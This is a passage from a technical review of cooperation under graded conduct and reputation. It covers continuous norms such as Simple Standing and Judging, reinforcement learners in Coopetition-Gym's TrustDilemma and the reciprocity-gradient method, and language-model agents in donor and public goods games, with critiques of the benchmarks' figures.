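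Lee and colleagues found that, besides justified punishment, recovery requires observers to approve of helping someone in bad standing, even when the donor is in bad standing too. L1 and L3 meet all these conditions. Recovery is faster under L1 because donors in bad standing help everyone, including others in bad standing. In simulations with 50 agents and initial ratings between 0.9 and 1, L1 and L3 were the only two of the leading eight whose average shortfall clearly fell towards zero.

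Reacting less strongly to shortfalls speeds up recovery but makes stinginess more profitable. If Aₓ, A_z and Bₓ are all 0, small shortfalls shrink quickly when the product A_y B_y is below 1, but the benefit-cost condition requires the product to be above c/b. The table shows this trade-off when errors lower standing by 0.01 per round.

| A_y B_y | Approximate lasting loss of standing | Benefit-cost ratio needed |
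|---|---|---|
| 1 (Simple Standing) | 0.10 | Above 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.05 | Above 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Above 2 |

Wahl and Nowak's reactive strategies face the same trade-off in direct reciprocity.

### Finer scores when observers disagree

Near full cooperation, ratings differ only slightly. Larger disagreements are harder to contain, particularly when a single mistaken observation can turn a good rating into a bad one. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finer scores help. Donors could only cooperate or defect, but each observer kept a private whole-number score for every agent. The score rose by 1 when the observer judged an act good and fell by 1 when the observer judged it bad, within fixed limits. Observers considered an agent good if its score was at least 0.

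A simple calculation shows how a wider scale protects both honest agents and cheats. Suppose an observer sees everything a donor does, and all the recipients are in good standing. In the middle column of the table, the donor always cooperates, but the observer misperceives 5% of acts. In the last column, the donor defects at random 30% of the time, and the observer makes no mistakes.

| Possible scores | Time the cooperator counts as bad | Time the occasional defector counts as bad |
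|---|---|---|
| 2 (good or bad) | 5% | 30% |
| 3 (−1 to 1) | 0.3% | 11% |
| 11 (−5 to 5) | About 1 in 47 million | 0.6% |

With b = 5 and c = 1, the occasional defector saves 0.3 points per encounter as a donor. If others refuse to help it whenever its reputation counts as bad, it loses 1.5 points per encounter as a recipient on a two-score scale, 0.57 on a three-score scale, and 0.03 on an eleven-score scale. The eleven-score scale nearly eliminates undeserved punishment, but it also makes occasional defection profitable.

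Schmid and colleagues found strong evidence that finer scores make recovery from a single disagreement more likely and faster in a population using one norm. They then simulated evolution with 50 agents, using the same values of b and c, 5% observation errors and scores from −5 to 5. In each simulation, agents could use one of the leading eight, always cooperate or always defect.

L1, L2 and L7 each accounted for more than 80% of their populations on average, and L8 for almost 70%. When ratings could only be good or bad, L2 was the only norm to become so common. Cooperation reached almost 90% with L1, L2 and L7, and stayed around 85% when the error rate doubled to 10%.

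For the four successful norms, cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of scores, fewer than the eleven in the main simulations. Moving from two scores to three cut L2's share from 89% to 46%. The researchers suggest that a wide scale makes mistakes slower to correct, so agents go on helping defectors for too long. The simulations did not test whether agents could exploit the scale by defecting only occasionally, because none of the rivals did so.

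### Why Simple Standing passed one test and failed the other

Simple Standing, one of the two norms that recovered in the continuous model, rarely evolved in Schmid and colleagues' simulations. The difference is that L3 to L6 judge it good when a donor in bad standing defects against someone else in bad standing, so defectors can improve their standing by defecting against one another.

The continuous formulas show the same problem. When a donor gives nothing, Simple Standing assigns the donor a new standing of 1 − s, where s is the recipient's standing. An agent using this norm among defectors would therefore come to rate them all 0.5 and keep giving them half the maximum. Under L1, the new standing is the donor's previous standing multiplied by 1 − s, so the defectors' ratings fall towards 0. Their ratings also go to 0.5 under L4, L5 and L6, and to 0 under L2, L7 and L8, which matches the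 split in the evolutionary simulations.

| Norm | Small errors near full cooperation | Evolution against defectors, with eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Heal | Common |
| L2 | Grow | Common |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | Heal slowly | Rare |
| L4 | Heal extremely slowly | Rare |
| L5 and L6 (Stern Judging) | Grow | Rare |
| L7 | Persist | Common |
| L8 (Judging) | Grow | Common |

L1 is the only norm that does well in both columns. The first test uses graded conduct and starts with everyone cooperating under one norm, while the second uses binary conduct and requires a norm to spread among defectors. L1 has therefore not yet passed a test that combines graded conduct with evolution against full defectors.

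### Observers who make more mistakes than others

*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) uses the continuous formulas to study populations in which some observers make more errors than others. Each agent has its own probability of reversing an assessment, from 0 to one half, at which point its ratings are random. The analysis uses graded ratings and gifts, but the simulations that check it use binary ones.

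Under Simple Standing, the analysis predicts that an observer who never errs will rate others at about 0.75 on average, while one who judges at random will rate them at 0.5. Careless observers are therefore harsher and give less. Even the most careful observers give average ratings far below 1, so results that assume almost perfect standing do not apply to this population.

L8, or Judging, was the only norm under which careless observers rated others more highly than careful observers did. Le and Baek argue that this norm protects best against assessment errors because it heavily punishes agents who make them. An agent that misjudges a recipient may help someone in bad standing or refuse someone in good standing. Both actions are bad under Judging, and a donor can regain good standing only by helping a recipient in good standing.

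This does not make Judging a good norm for cooperation. Earlier work with private binary ratings found that Judging split populations into many hostile groups and produced the least cooperation of the leading eight norms. Judging did considerably better with finer scores in Schmid and colleagues' simulations, but those simulations gave every observer the same error rate.

*Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) also combines graded gifts and private ratings with error rates that differ between observers. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) uses the same kind of model to study how private opinions can produce a public reputation.

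Binary standing remains common in other recent work. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* assumes that everyone shares the same good or bad rating of each agent. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) covers a wider range of games, including snowdrift games, but also keeps reputations binary. Researchers supply the assessment rules in all these models, but in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the learning agents assign reputations themselves.

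## Agents that learn by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The agent's policy is the resulting rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Birk's agents used a simple form of reinforcement learning in which they kept a score for each of a few ready-made strategies. Most of the agents described below use neural networks and can produce any level of cooperation.

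### Why immediate rewards teach an agent to give less

Suppose two learners play the linear game with B = 3 and C = 1, and both vary their levels slightly to explore. If neither agent's level depends on the other's, each earns more on average when it gives less, so both lower their levels until they give nothing. Evolving populations also end up giving nothing, but these agents do so without copying anyone.

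An agent that also counts future rewards can learn to give more if its partner gives enough in return. But if the partner has not yet learned to reciprocate, the agent can't discover that giving more could raise its future rewards. Even when the partner does reciprocate, the effect is hard to detect. If the partner changes how much it gives by 0.1 while exploring, the agent's reward changes by 0.3 points, three times what the agent loses by giving an extra 0.1. The agent has to average over many encounters, and by then the partner may have learned to behave differently.

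### TrustDilemma and its payoffs

*Coopetition-Gym v1*, by Vik Pant and Eric Yu, describes a software package of 20 games for testing learning programs. Four of the games are modelled on real business relationships. "Coopetition" is a business term for cooperating and competing with the same partner. In the game called TrustDilemma, two agents each receive 100 units per step and choose how many to contribute. A run lasts 100 steps but ends early if average trust falls below 0.05.

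According to the game's documentation, Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, an agent that contributes a while its partner contributes b earns

(100 − a) + 20 ln(1 + a) + ½√(ab) × (1 + 0.7m/100),

where m is the smaller of the two contributions. The first term is what the agent keeps, the second is value that its contribution creates for itself, and the third is its half of a joint product. The table shows what the formula gives before trust affects the payoffs.

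| Agent contributes | Partner contributes | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 19 | 0 | 140.9 | 100.0 |
| 34 | 34 | 158.2 | 158.2 |
| 78 | 100 | 177.7 | 160.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 177.3 | 177.3 |

In TrustDilemma, an agent does best by contributing 19 units even if its partner contributes nothing. If both contribute the same amount, somewhere between about 28 and 34 units, neither gains by changing alone. This fits the documentation, which puts the selfish one-shot choice near 35. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* lists the same figure and gives 100 as the best choice for the pair. TrustDilemma therefore differs from a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, where the selfish choice is 0. It also falls outside Doebeli and colleagues' definition of the continuous game, because contributors share in the benefit they create.

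Under this formula, an agent also gains very little by giving less, although the documentation presents the game as a test of whether agents can resist short-term gains. When both agents contribute 100, one that cuts back to 78 gains less than 0.4 points, while its partner loses almost 17. The most an agent can gain by cutting back alone from any shared level is about 1.2 points, less than 1% of its payoff. Under the interpolated payoff, by contrast, defecting against a full cooperator raises a player's score from 3 to 5. The documentation page also lists lower payoffs than the formula gives, such as 72.3 points each at 35 and 112.5 at 100, so the program may calculate payoffs differently.

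### Trust as a rule of the game

The trust equations come from an earlier report by Pant and Yu. An agent's trust in its partner, T, lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5 in TrustDilemma. After each step, the program compares the partner's contribution with a baseline and converts the difference into a signal s between −1 and 1. If s is positive, trust rises by

0.10 × s × (1 − T).

If s is negative, trust falls by

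0.30 × |s| × T.

Pant and Yu describe trust as eroding three times faster than it builds, but the ratio is exactly three only when trust (T) is 0.5. When T is 0.9, the strongest negative signal lowers trust by 0.27 and the strongest positive signal raises it by 0.01. The agent's partner then needs 13 fully cooperative steps to repair one full defection, compared with three when T is 0.5.

The formula for the signal also affects how much the graded choice matters. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, s is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference in units, which levels off quickly. A partner who contributes 2 units more than the baseline produces a signal of 0.96, and one who contributes 50 more produces a signal of 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust would therefore depend on whether the partner contributes more or less than the baseline, and hardly at all on the size of the difference. The game's documentation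 instead divides the difference by the baseline, which preserves more of the graded information. It also sets the two rates at 0.15 and 0.45.

The documentation also describes lasting damage to reputation. A serious shortfall adds 0.5 to a damage score, which then fades by 2% per step, and trust can't exceed 1 minus that score. One such shortfall lowers the limit on trust to 0.5, and the limit takes about 80 steps to return to 0.9. According to the documentation, full recovery is impossible, which is nearly true within a 100-step run. A second serious shortfall immediately after the first would lower the limit to 0.01.

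The program multiplies both agents' payoffs by a factor that rises with trust. An agent can therefore gain by cooperating even if its partner never changes what it contributes. If both agents contribute nothing, trust drops below 0.05 within three steps, and they lose the payoffs from the rest of the run.

The learning agents choose only how much to contribute. Pant and Yu decided how trust forms, how quickly it breaks down and what it is worth. If the agents learn to cooperate, that shows they can discover a benefit built into the game, but not that trust would develop among learners without these rules.

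### Three ways to reward the same behaviour

*Coopetition-Gym v1* trains agents under three reward settings while keeping each game's payoffs the same. The private setting rewards an agent with its own payoff. The integrated setting adds a fraction D of the partner's payoff, and the cooperative setting gives both agents the average of the two payoffs.

The linear game with B = 3 and C = 1 shows how much this choice determines before the agents start learning. The table shows how an agent's reward changes when it gives one more unit.

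| Reward setting | Change in reward | When giving is worthwhile in a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Private | −1 | Never |
| Integrated | −1 + 3D | If D is above 1/3 |
| Cooperative | +1 | Always |

The threshold for D is C/B, the same as the response an agent needs from its partner under direct reciprocity, but in the integrated setting the partner doesn't need to respond.

The change is just as large in TrustDilemma. If each agent counts half of its partner's payoff toward its own reward, the formula above makes any shared contribution from about 37 to 100 stable in a single step, because neither agent can raise its reward by changing alone. The agents still have to settle on a high level together. Pant and Yu calibrated higher weights, 0.64 and 0.86, for a game based on Samsung and Sony.

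### What the learners earned

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on all 20 games. For the integrated setting, they published averages that combine TrustDilemma with four other trust games. Five games based on reciprocity form another group. The table shows a selection.

| Program | How it works | Trust games | Reciprocity games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | Agents learn separately, with a bonus for varied choices | 65,496 | 122,285 |
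| COMA | Training estimates each agent's contribution using shared information | 58,567 | 126,145 |
| Tit for tat | Copies the partner, no learning | 44,762 | 110,098 |
| LOLA | Accounts for how the partner learns | 41,160 | 78,460 |
| Random | Picks a level at random | 32,418 | 42,680 |
| MAPPO | Updates in small steps using shared information | 28,990 | 62,120 |
| SelfPlay_PPO | One policy trains against itself | 17,510 | 28,840 |

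Scores depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. In the trust games, ISAC earned almost four times as much as SelfPlay_PPO, and some learners did worse than agents that chose at random. In the reciprocity games, tit for tat outscored 12 of the 16 learning algorithms. One algorithm's low score therefore doesn't show that cooperation is unprofitable in a game, since another algorithm may learn to cooperate profitably.

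LOLA's result in the trust games is suspicious because its average and standard deviation match, to the last digit, those of REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm that does not account for how its partner learns. The two programs may have behaved identically in these games. If so, the result is little evidence of whether anticipating a partner's learning helps.

The reward setting also affected which algorithms did best. In 11 of the 20 games, switching from private to integrated rewards changed whether separately trained agents or those trained with shared information did better.

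Pant and Yu measured the effect of counting a partner's payoff by subtracting each algorithm's private return from its integrated return and dividing the result by the integrated return. The median was 24% in the trust games. But the integrated return already includes part of the partner's payoff. If two agents earned equal payoffs, behaved identically in both settings and counted half of each other's payoff, the measure would be 33%. A positive value therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents behaved differently.

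A negative value is more informative, because it means the agent's return fell even though its reward included an extra source of points. MAPPO in TrustDilemma had the most negative value in the study. Counting the partner's payoff apparently led MAPPO to learn worse behaviour there, perhaps by making training less stable.

In the documentation's separate results table for TrustDilemma, MAPPO does best, with a return of 162.8 and an average contribution of 68% of the maximum. IPPO, a version in which agents learn separately, earns 145.2 and contributes 62%. These returns are supposed to cover both agents over a whole run, but according to the same page, two agents contributing 35 earn 144.6 together in a single step. The trust figures are also inconsistent. With a baseline of 35, two agents who always contribute 50 should reach almost complete trust within 100 steps, but the table gives 0.56.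 Coopetition-Gym's *Benchmark Results* describes the project's full comparison as forthcoming, and the earlier figures are too inconsistent to show how much learners cooperate in this game.

### Tests for late defection

Players who know when a game will end have a reason to defect near the end. Pant and Yu tested the effect of late defection by having both agents contribute half their units and then switching one to full defection at various points in the second half of the run. In 504 tests across the 20 games, the switch never helped the defector at its partner's expense.

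In TrustDilemma, the payoff formula alone could produce this result, without trust. If an agent cuts its contribution from 50 to 0 while its partner contributes 50, its payoff falls from 162.4 to 100, because it loses the value that its contribution created for itself. A smaller cut, to 40, would raise its payoff to 162.9, so testing only full defection can miss gains from small reductions. In the tests, an agent that reduced its contribution gradually over the last fifth of the run similarly gained at its partners' expense in 6 of the 20 games, though by no more than 0.41%.

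### A reward for reciprocity

ReciprocalDilemma, another two-agent game in the package, adds a reciprocity term to each agent's reward. The term rises when the partner contributes more than its own recent average and falls when the partner contributes less. Its size also varies with trust and with how much the agent depends on its partner.

The recent average covers five steps in the published formula, so only changes in the partner's contribution count. If a partner moves from 20 to 60 and stays there, the agent receives the bonus for five steps and then nothing, because the average has reached 60. A partner who always contributes 100 produces no bonus, just like one who always contributes 0.

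The term also depends on the partner's current contribution, not the agent's own. It makes an increase in the partner's generosity more valuable to the agent, but it doesn't directly reward the agent for returning that generosity. Any reciprocity must come from how the two policies respond to each other over time.

### Following a gift through gossip

Reputation makes learning harder because the reward for a gift comes later and from other agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a game where conduct and reputation both vary by degree. At each step, a donor sees a recipient's reputation and gives an amount between 0 and 1. The recipient then sends a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor, which becomes part of the donor's reputation. A learner must work out how much to give and what to signal about others. The signals have no fixed meaning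 for the learner, so it must find out how other agents react to them.

Standard methods try to infer the value of a gift from the rewards that follow it over many trials. Lin and colleagues instead calculate the effect link by link. For a single path, the change in a later donor's gift per extra unit given is

change in signal per unit given × change in reputation per unit of signal × change in later gift per unit of reputation.

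Suppose these three numbers are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, where 0.25 means that a reputation is the average of the last four signals. Their product is 0.18, so if the agent gives an extra 0.1, each later donor gives it 0.018 more. With B = 3 and C = 1, the agent loses 0.1 points by giving and gains 0.054 from each of those donors. It gains overall if at least two of them give to it before the signal drops out of the average.

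Other paths are longer. If Ann's standing rises, Ben gives her more, so Ann rates Ben more highly and Cleo then gives Ben more. The number of such paths grows quickly with the number of agents and encounters. The program adds up their effects using automatic differentiation, the technique that calculates how to adjust the weights in a neural network. It records a sequence of encounters as one calculation and works backwards from the agent's total reward to its policy.

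The learner needs to know how the other agents respond, but it can't see this directly. It therefore trains a private model of each opponent on their past encounters and holds those models fixed while it practises against them. It then updates the models with data from new encounters.

Graded choice is useful here because the calculation depends on small changes, such as giving 0.51 instead of 0.50. The binary game has only two moves and doesn't allow such changes, so Lin and colleagues had to use a smooth approximation to apply the method to it, which introduces some bias.

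### Learning against opponents who already discriminate

In the main test, the learner faced two opponents with fixed rules. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. To do well, the learner had to maintain its own reputation through its gifts and use its signals to raise the cooperative opponent's reputation.

The new method reached 99% of the payoff in a full-cooperation reference case. It did equally well when given the opponents' actual rules, which suggests that the private models were accurate enough. The standard methods DPG, DDPG and TD3 settled on constant outputs in every test where the best policy depended on reputation. In the main test, TD3 gave almost nothing to anyone, which avoids the cost of giving but forgoes later help.

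Performance fell from 99% to 79% when each donor met each recipient only once per run. The learner still adjusted its gifts to reputation, but its signals became constant because praise could no longer bring it more gifts. It could signal about the cooperative opponent only after receiving the one gift that opponent would give it, and the other opponent gave nothing regardless of the signal.

In larger groups of 5 to 30 agents, the method stayed at 93–95% when it learned how much to give to opponents using Stern Judging, which penalises generosity towards agents in bad standing. In the binary game, it also learned to defect against Stern Judging opponents when they were in good standing, earning the temptation payoff of 5. The method searches for the strategy with the highest payoff against the agents it meets, which is not always cooperation.

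All these opponents followed fixed rules that responded to reputation. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to fit into a community where reputation already matters, but not how such a community could arise. If no donor takes reputation into account, the last of the three numbers in the calculation is zero, and so is the benefit of a better reputation. Without some other form of reciprocity, giving would then only lower the agent's payoff, so an agent using this method would also learn to give less.

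### Paying agents for a good reputation

Rewarding reputation directly is one way to start cooperation. In LR2, a method from Ren and colleagues, learning agents assign reputations to one another, and an agent's reward is scaled according to its reputation. This gives an agent a reason to seek a good reputation even before others treat it better for having one. Part of the incentive is built into the program, as it is with trust in TrustDilemma. Lin and colleagues instead leave the game's payoffs unchanged.

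LR2 was among the methods that settled on constant outputs in Lin and colleagues' tests, and in the main test it gave almost nothing. That test put a single learner among opponents with fixed rules, while LR2's design relies on agents that learn to judge one another. The result therefore does not show that LR2 would fail in a population of LR2 agents.

The table compares what is graded in each of these settings and what the other agents do.

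| Setting | Conduct | Trust or reputation | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustDilemma | Graded, 0 to 100 | Graded, set by a formula | One partner, which also learns |
| IndirectReciprocity, a four-agent game in Coopetition-Gym | Graded, 0 to 100 | A public score based on recent cooperation | Three others, which also learn |
| The reciprocity gradient | Graded, 0 to 1 | Graded signals, with the learner choosing its own | Fixed rules |
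| LR2 in Lin and colleagues' comparison | Graded, 0 to 1 | Graded signals | Fixed rules |

Earlier work suggests that public reputations alone may not be enough for learning agents to start cooperating. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nicolas Anastassacos and others, in which agents learned to play a donation game with public reputation labels. Cooperation emerged only when some agents had fixed strategies or when agents received an extra reward based on how they would fare against copies of themselves.

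## Language model agents that choose how much to give

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. In a simulation, this text (the prompt) states the rules and describes what has happened so far. The model replies with an amount to give, and the program awards the payoffs and writes the next prompt. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so an agent can respond to its partners' behaviour only if the prompt describes it.

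*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses a simple version with two models and 20 rounds. In each round, both models receive 10 points, and each contributes a whole number of them to a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. A model that contributes x while its partner contributes y therefore ends the round with

10 − 0.2x + 0.8y

points. This is the linear cost-benefit payoff plus a constant, so the game is a Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma in which help is worth four times its cost.

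The prompt can also set a goal. Some prompts in this study tell the model to put its own payoff first, some give it a collective goal, and some give it no goal. A model that contributes everything when given a collective goal may simply be following instructions.

### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combines graded giving with reputation and selection. Twelve agents, all using the same model, start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. The donor in each pair chooses how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The roles swap in the next round. Agents are prompted to maximise their own final total.

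The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the receiver of that gift had given away in the round before, and so on for up to three gifts. Each agent follows a one-sentence strategy that it wrote before the game. When the game ends, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

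Average final resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. These averages exaggerate differences in generosity because gifts compound. Agents finish with an average of about 394 units if every donor gives half its resources, about 931 if every donor gives 60%, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

Vallinder and Hughes intended that no two agents would meet twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity. But some pairs must meet again over 12 rounds, because each of the 12 agents has only 11 possible partners, and alternating roles reduces that to six. A donor sees no record of its own past encounters, however, so it could repay a partner directly only if it happened to appear in the chain of gifts it is shown.

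In the tenth generation, for example, one Claude agent opened by giving 62%. After that, apart from minor adjustments, it took a weighted average of the three gifts in the chain, with most weight on the recipient's own, and added 19 percentage points, up to a limit of 89%. If everyone used this strategy, giving would soon reach the limit. A GPT-4o agent from the tenth generation opened at 6% and never gave more than 42%.

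The Claude strategy gives only about a quarter of its resources to a recipient who gave nothing, but it does not punish small reductions. In a population giving 89%, an agent that cut its gifts to 65% would still receive 89% from donors, because the extra 19 points cover the shortfall. Forgiving strategies in Wahl and Nowak's model failed in a similar way. Ten generations of 12 agents may be too few for an agent that gives less to appear and spread.

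When the researchers shortened the chain to one gift, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer grew with Gemini, possibly because a longer chain lets donors excuse a recipient who gave little to someone stingy, as under Simple Standing. A longer chain also shows donors more about how generous the population is, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. With this option, average resources rose for Claude agents, fell substantially for Gemini agents and barely changed for GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%. Five runs contain 7,200 encounters, so the Claude agents punished only about four times, which can hardly explain the gain directly. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the five runs may have gone better by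 chance.

### Selection or a bias in rewriting

New agents modify the survivors' advice, which could change generosity even without selection. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, giving would rise even if the program chose the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this possibility. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

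Selection may also have contributed. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, but this was true in only two generations of GPT-4o's. A run without selection would show the effect of rewriting alone. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a condition, but its agents do not know the rules of their market, so they cannot plan a strategy as the donor game's agents do.

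*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests newer models from several companies, but it uses the binary game. Neither study repeats the donor game, so the ranking of models from that game applies only to the three versions tested in 2024.

### Do reasoning models give less?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. Before deciding how many to contribute, it chose between a group whose members could reward and fine one another and a group whose members could not. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. The prompts did not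 state a goal.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributed 15 or more | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 44% | 51% |
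| o1-mini | 5.39 | 24% | 69% |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all gave less on average than the four ordinary ones. O1-preview and o3-mini at low effort both averaged just over 9 tokens, but o3-mini's contributions were mostly moderate, while o1-preview usually gave either a lot or very little. A study that allowed only full or zero contributions could not have shown this difference.

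The results do not show that reasoning itself reduces giving, because the two kinds of model also differ in their training. The three o3-mini rows compare the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with effort. But at high effort the agents earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Fines probably account for much of this loss, since each one cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

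*CoopEval*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. It also found that binding contracts and third-party mediators restored cooperation more effectively than repetition or reputation.

### Contributions that do not decline

People in repeated public goods games typically start by contributing about half of what they have, then give less over time. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models do the same, using groups of four, ten rounds and 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member.

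*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports full results for 11 models with publicly available weights. Eight came within 10 percentage points of the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. Contributions fell in only one model, Qwen3-32B, stayed the same in three and rose in seven. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from giving 55% of its tokens to giving 97%, while people end at about 15%.

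A simple program that based its contributions on what others gave reduced them from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern. The option to fine others usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on fines.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models gave more when the prompt described an open-ended game than when it described a fixed number of rounds. But they did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game and do not work out what each round implies. If so, a plausible first-round contribution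 is weak evidence of how a model will respond to others later.

### Gossip, ties and broken agreements

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025; published at a conference in May 2026), Ren, Fu and colleagues gave agents a system called RepuNet for judging and choosing partners. They tested it in three scenarios, two of them binary. The third is an investment scenario in which agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs. One agent, the trustee, proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the other accepts and invests, the money doubles, and the trustee can then keep or break the agreement.

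After each encounter, RepuNet prompts each agent to describe its partner's reputation in words and rate it. Each agent also decides whether to gossip about the partner and to whom. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how reliable earlier gossip was, then updates its opinion. Finally, agents decide whether to keep their ties to the agent in question. Cutting a tie removes that agent from their list of future partners.

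The simulation had 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini. Prompts described half as self-interested and half as altruistic. The table shows the average success rate of investments over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 98% |
| No gossip | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 26% |
| Neither | 17% |

Without RepuNet, agents still remembered their encounters but did not record judgments of one another. They formed loose clusters, broke their agreements and eventually lost their ties.

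Removing gossip made almost no difference. Without it, agents judged partners only from their own encounters, so they relied on trust rather than reputation as defined earlier. The investment result is therefore better evidence for recording opinions and choosing partners than for indirect reciprocity. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) isolates gossip more cleanly because no two agents can meet twice, but its donors can only give or refuse.

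RepuNet's prompts may also have encouraged cooperation directly, because they ask agents to judge themselves and others on trustworthiness and willingness to help. Agents without the system did not receive these prompts. To separate this effect from that of reputation, researchers could have agents write the same judgments. The researchers would then hide the judgments when agents choose partners and decide whether to keep agreements.

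### The right average from the wrong individuals

Even when a simulated society cooperates about as much as a human one, its members may behave differently from people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment with a binary game, keeping the same networks and payoffs. They first ran nine models on a grid of 625 agents and chose Llama 4 for the main tests because its average cooperation was closest to the human data.

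Cooperation among Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. Part of this agreement arises because Llama 4 was chosen from nine models as the best match to the human results on the grid. The second network, where some agents had many more neighbours than others, is therefore a fairer test. Cooperation there was similar to cooperation on the grid, both for Llama 4 agents and for people.

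The agents matched people's individual results less well. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. Llama 4 agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. On the uneven network, the spread among people was closer to what would result if everyone cooperated at random with the same probability than to the spread among Llama 4 agents.

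The agents also followed different rules from people. After they defected on the grid, their response to cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players improved some comparisons but did not correct this difference. A simulation like this could predict the average under familiar conditions and still be wrong about the effect of a new policy, which depends on how individuals respond.

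Graded games can have the same problem. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, Qwen3-14B agents contributed exactly half their tokens in the first round of every run. That matches the human average, but people's contributions vary widely.

### Wording, famous games and model versions

Bin Tareaf also changed details of the prompts that do not affect the rules. In the binary Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two moves in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. In the graded public goods game, presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 points. Changes of this kind had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content, such as a self-interested character, had one in 56 of 111.

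Multiplying all payoffs by the same number also leaves the dilemma unchanged. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it changed cooperation rates in tests of five models, by amounts that varied with the language. The languages are hard to compare because the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently.

A model may also recognise a famous game and repeat what its training data contained about the game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models. The larger ones almost always cooperated when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, but all four played an unsteady mixture when the labels were Circle and Square. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used colours as labels for this reason.

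Choosing an amount avoids the labels "cooperate" and "defect", but words such as "donate" and "contribute" also suggest what a good player does. Vallinder and Hughes note that a game may be more common in one model's training text than in another's. Differences between models in the donor game could therefore partly reflect what their training text contained about such games.

Results can also change between versions of a model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and reported these cooperation rates in the binary Prisoner's Dilemma.

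| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

Model size accounts for some of the variation in cooperation. GPT-5.4, a larger and later OpenAI model, cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 30 percentage points less than its larger models. A result for "GPT" or "Gemini" therefore means little without the exact version.

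### How much a few runs can show

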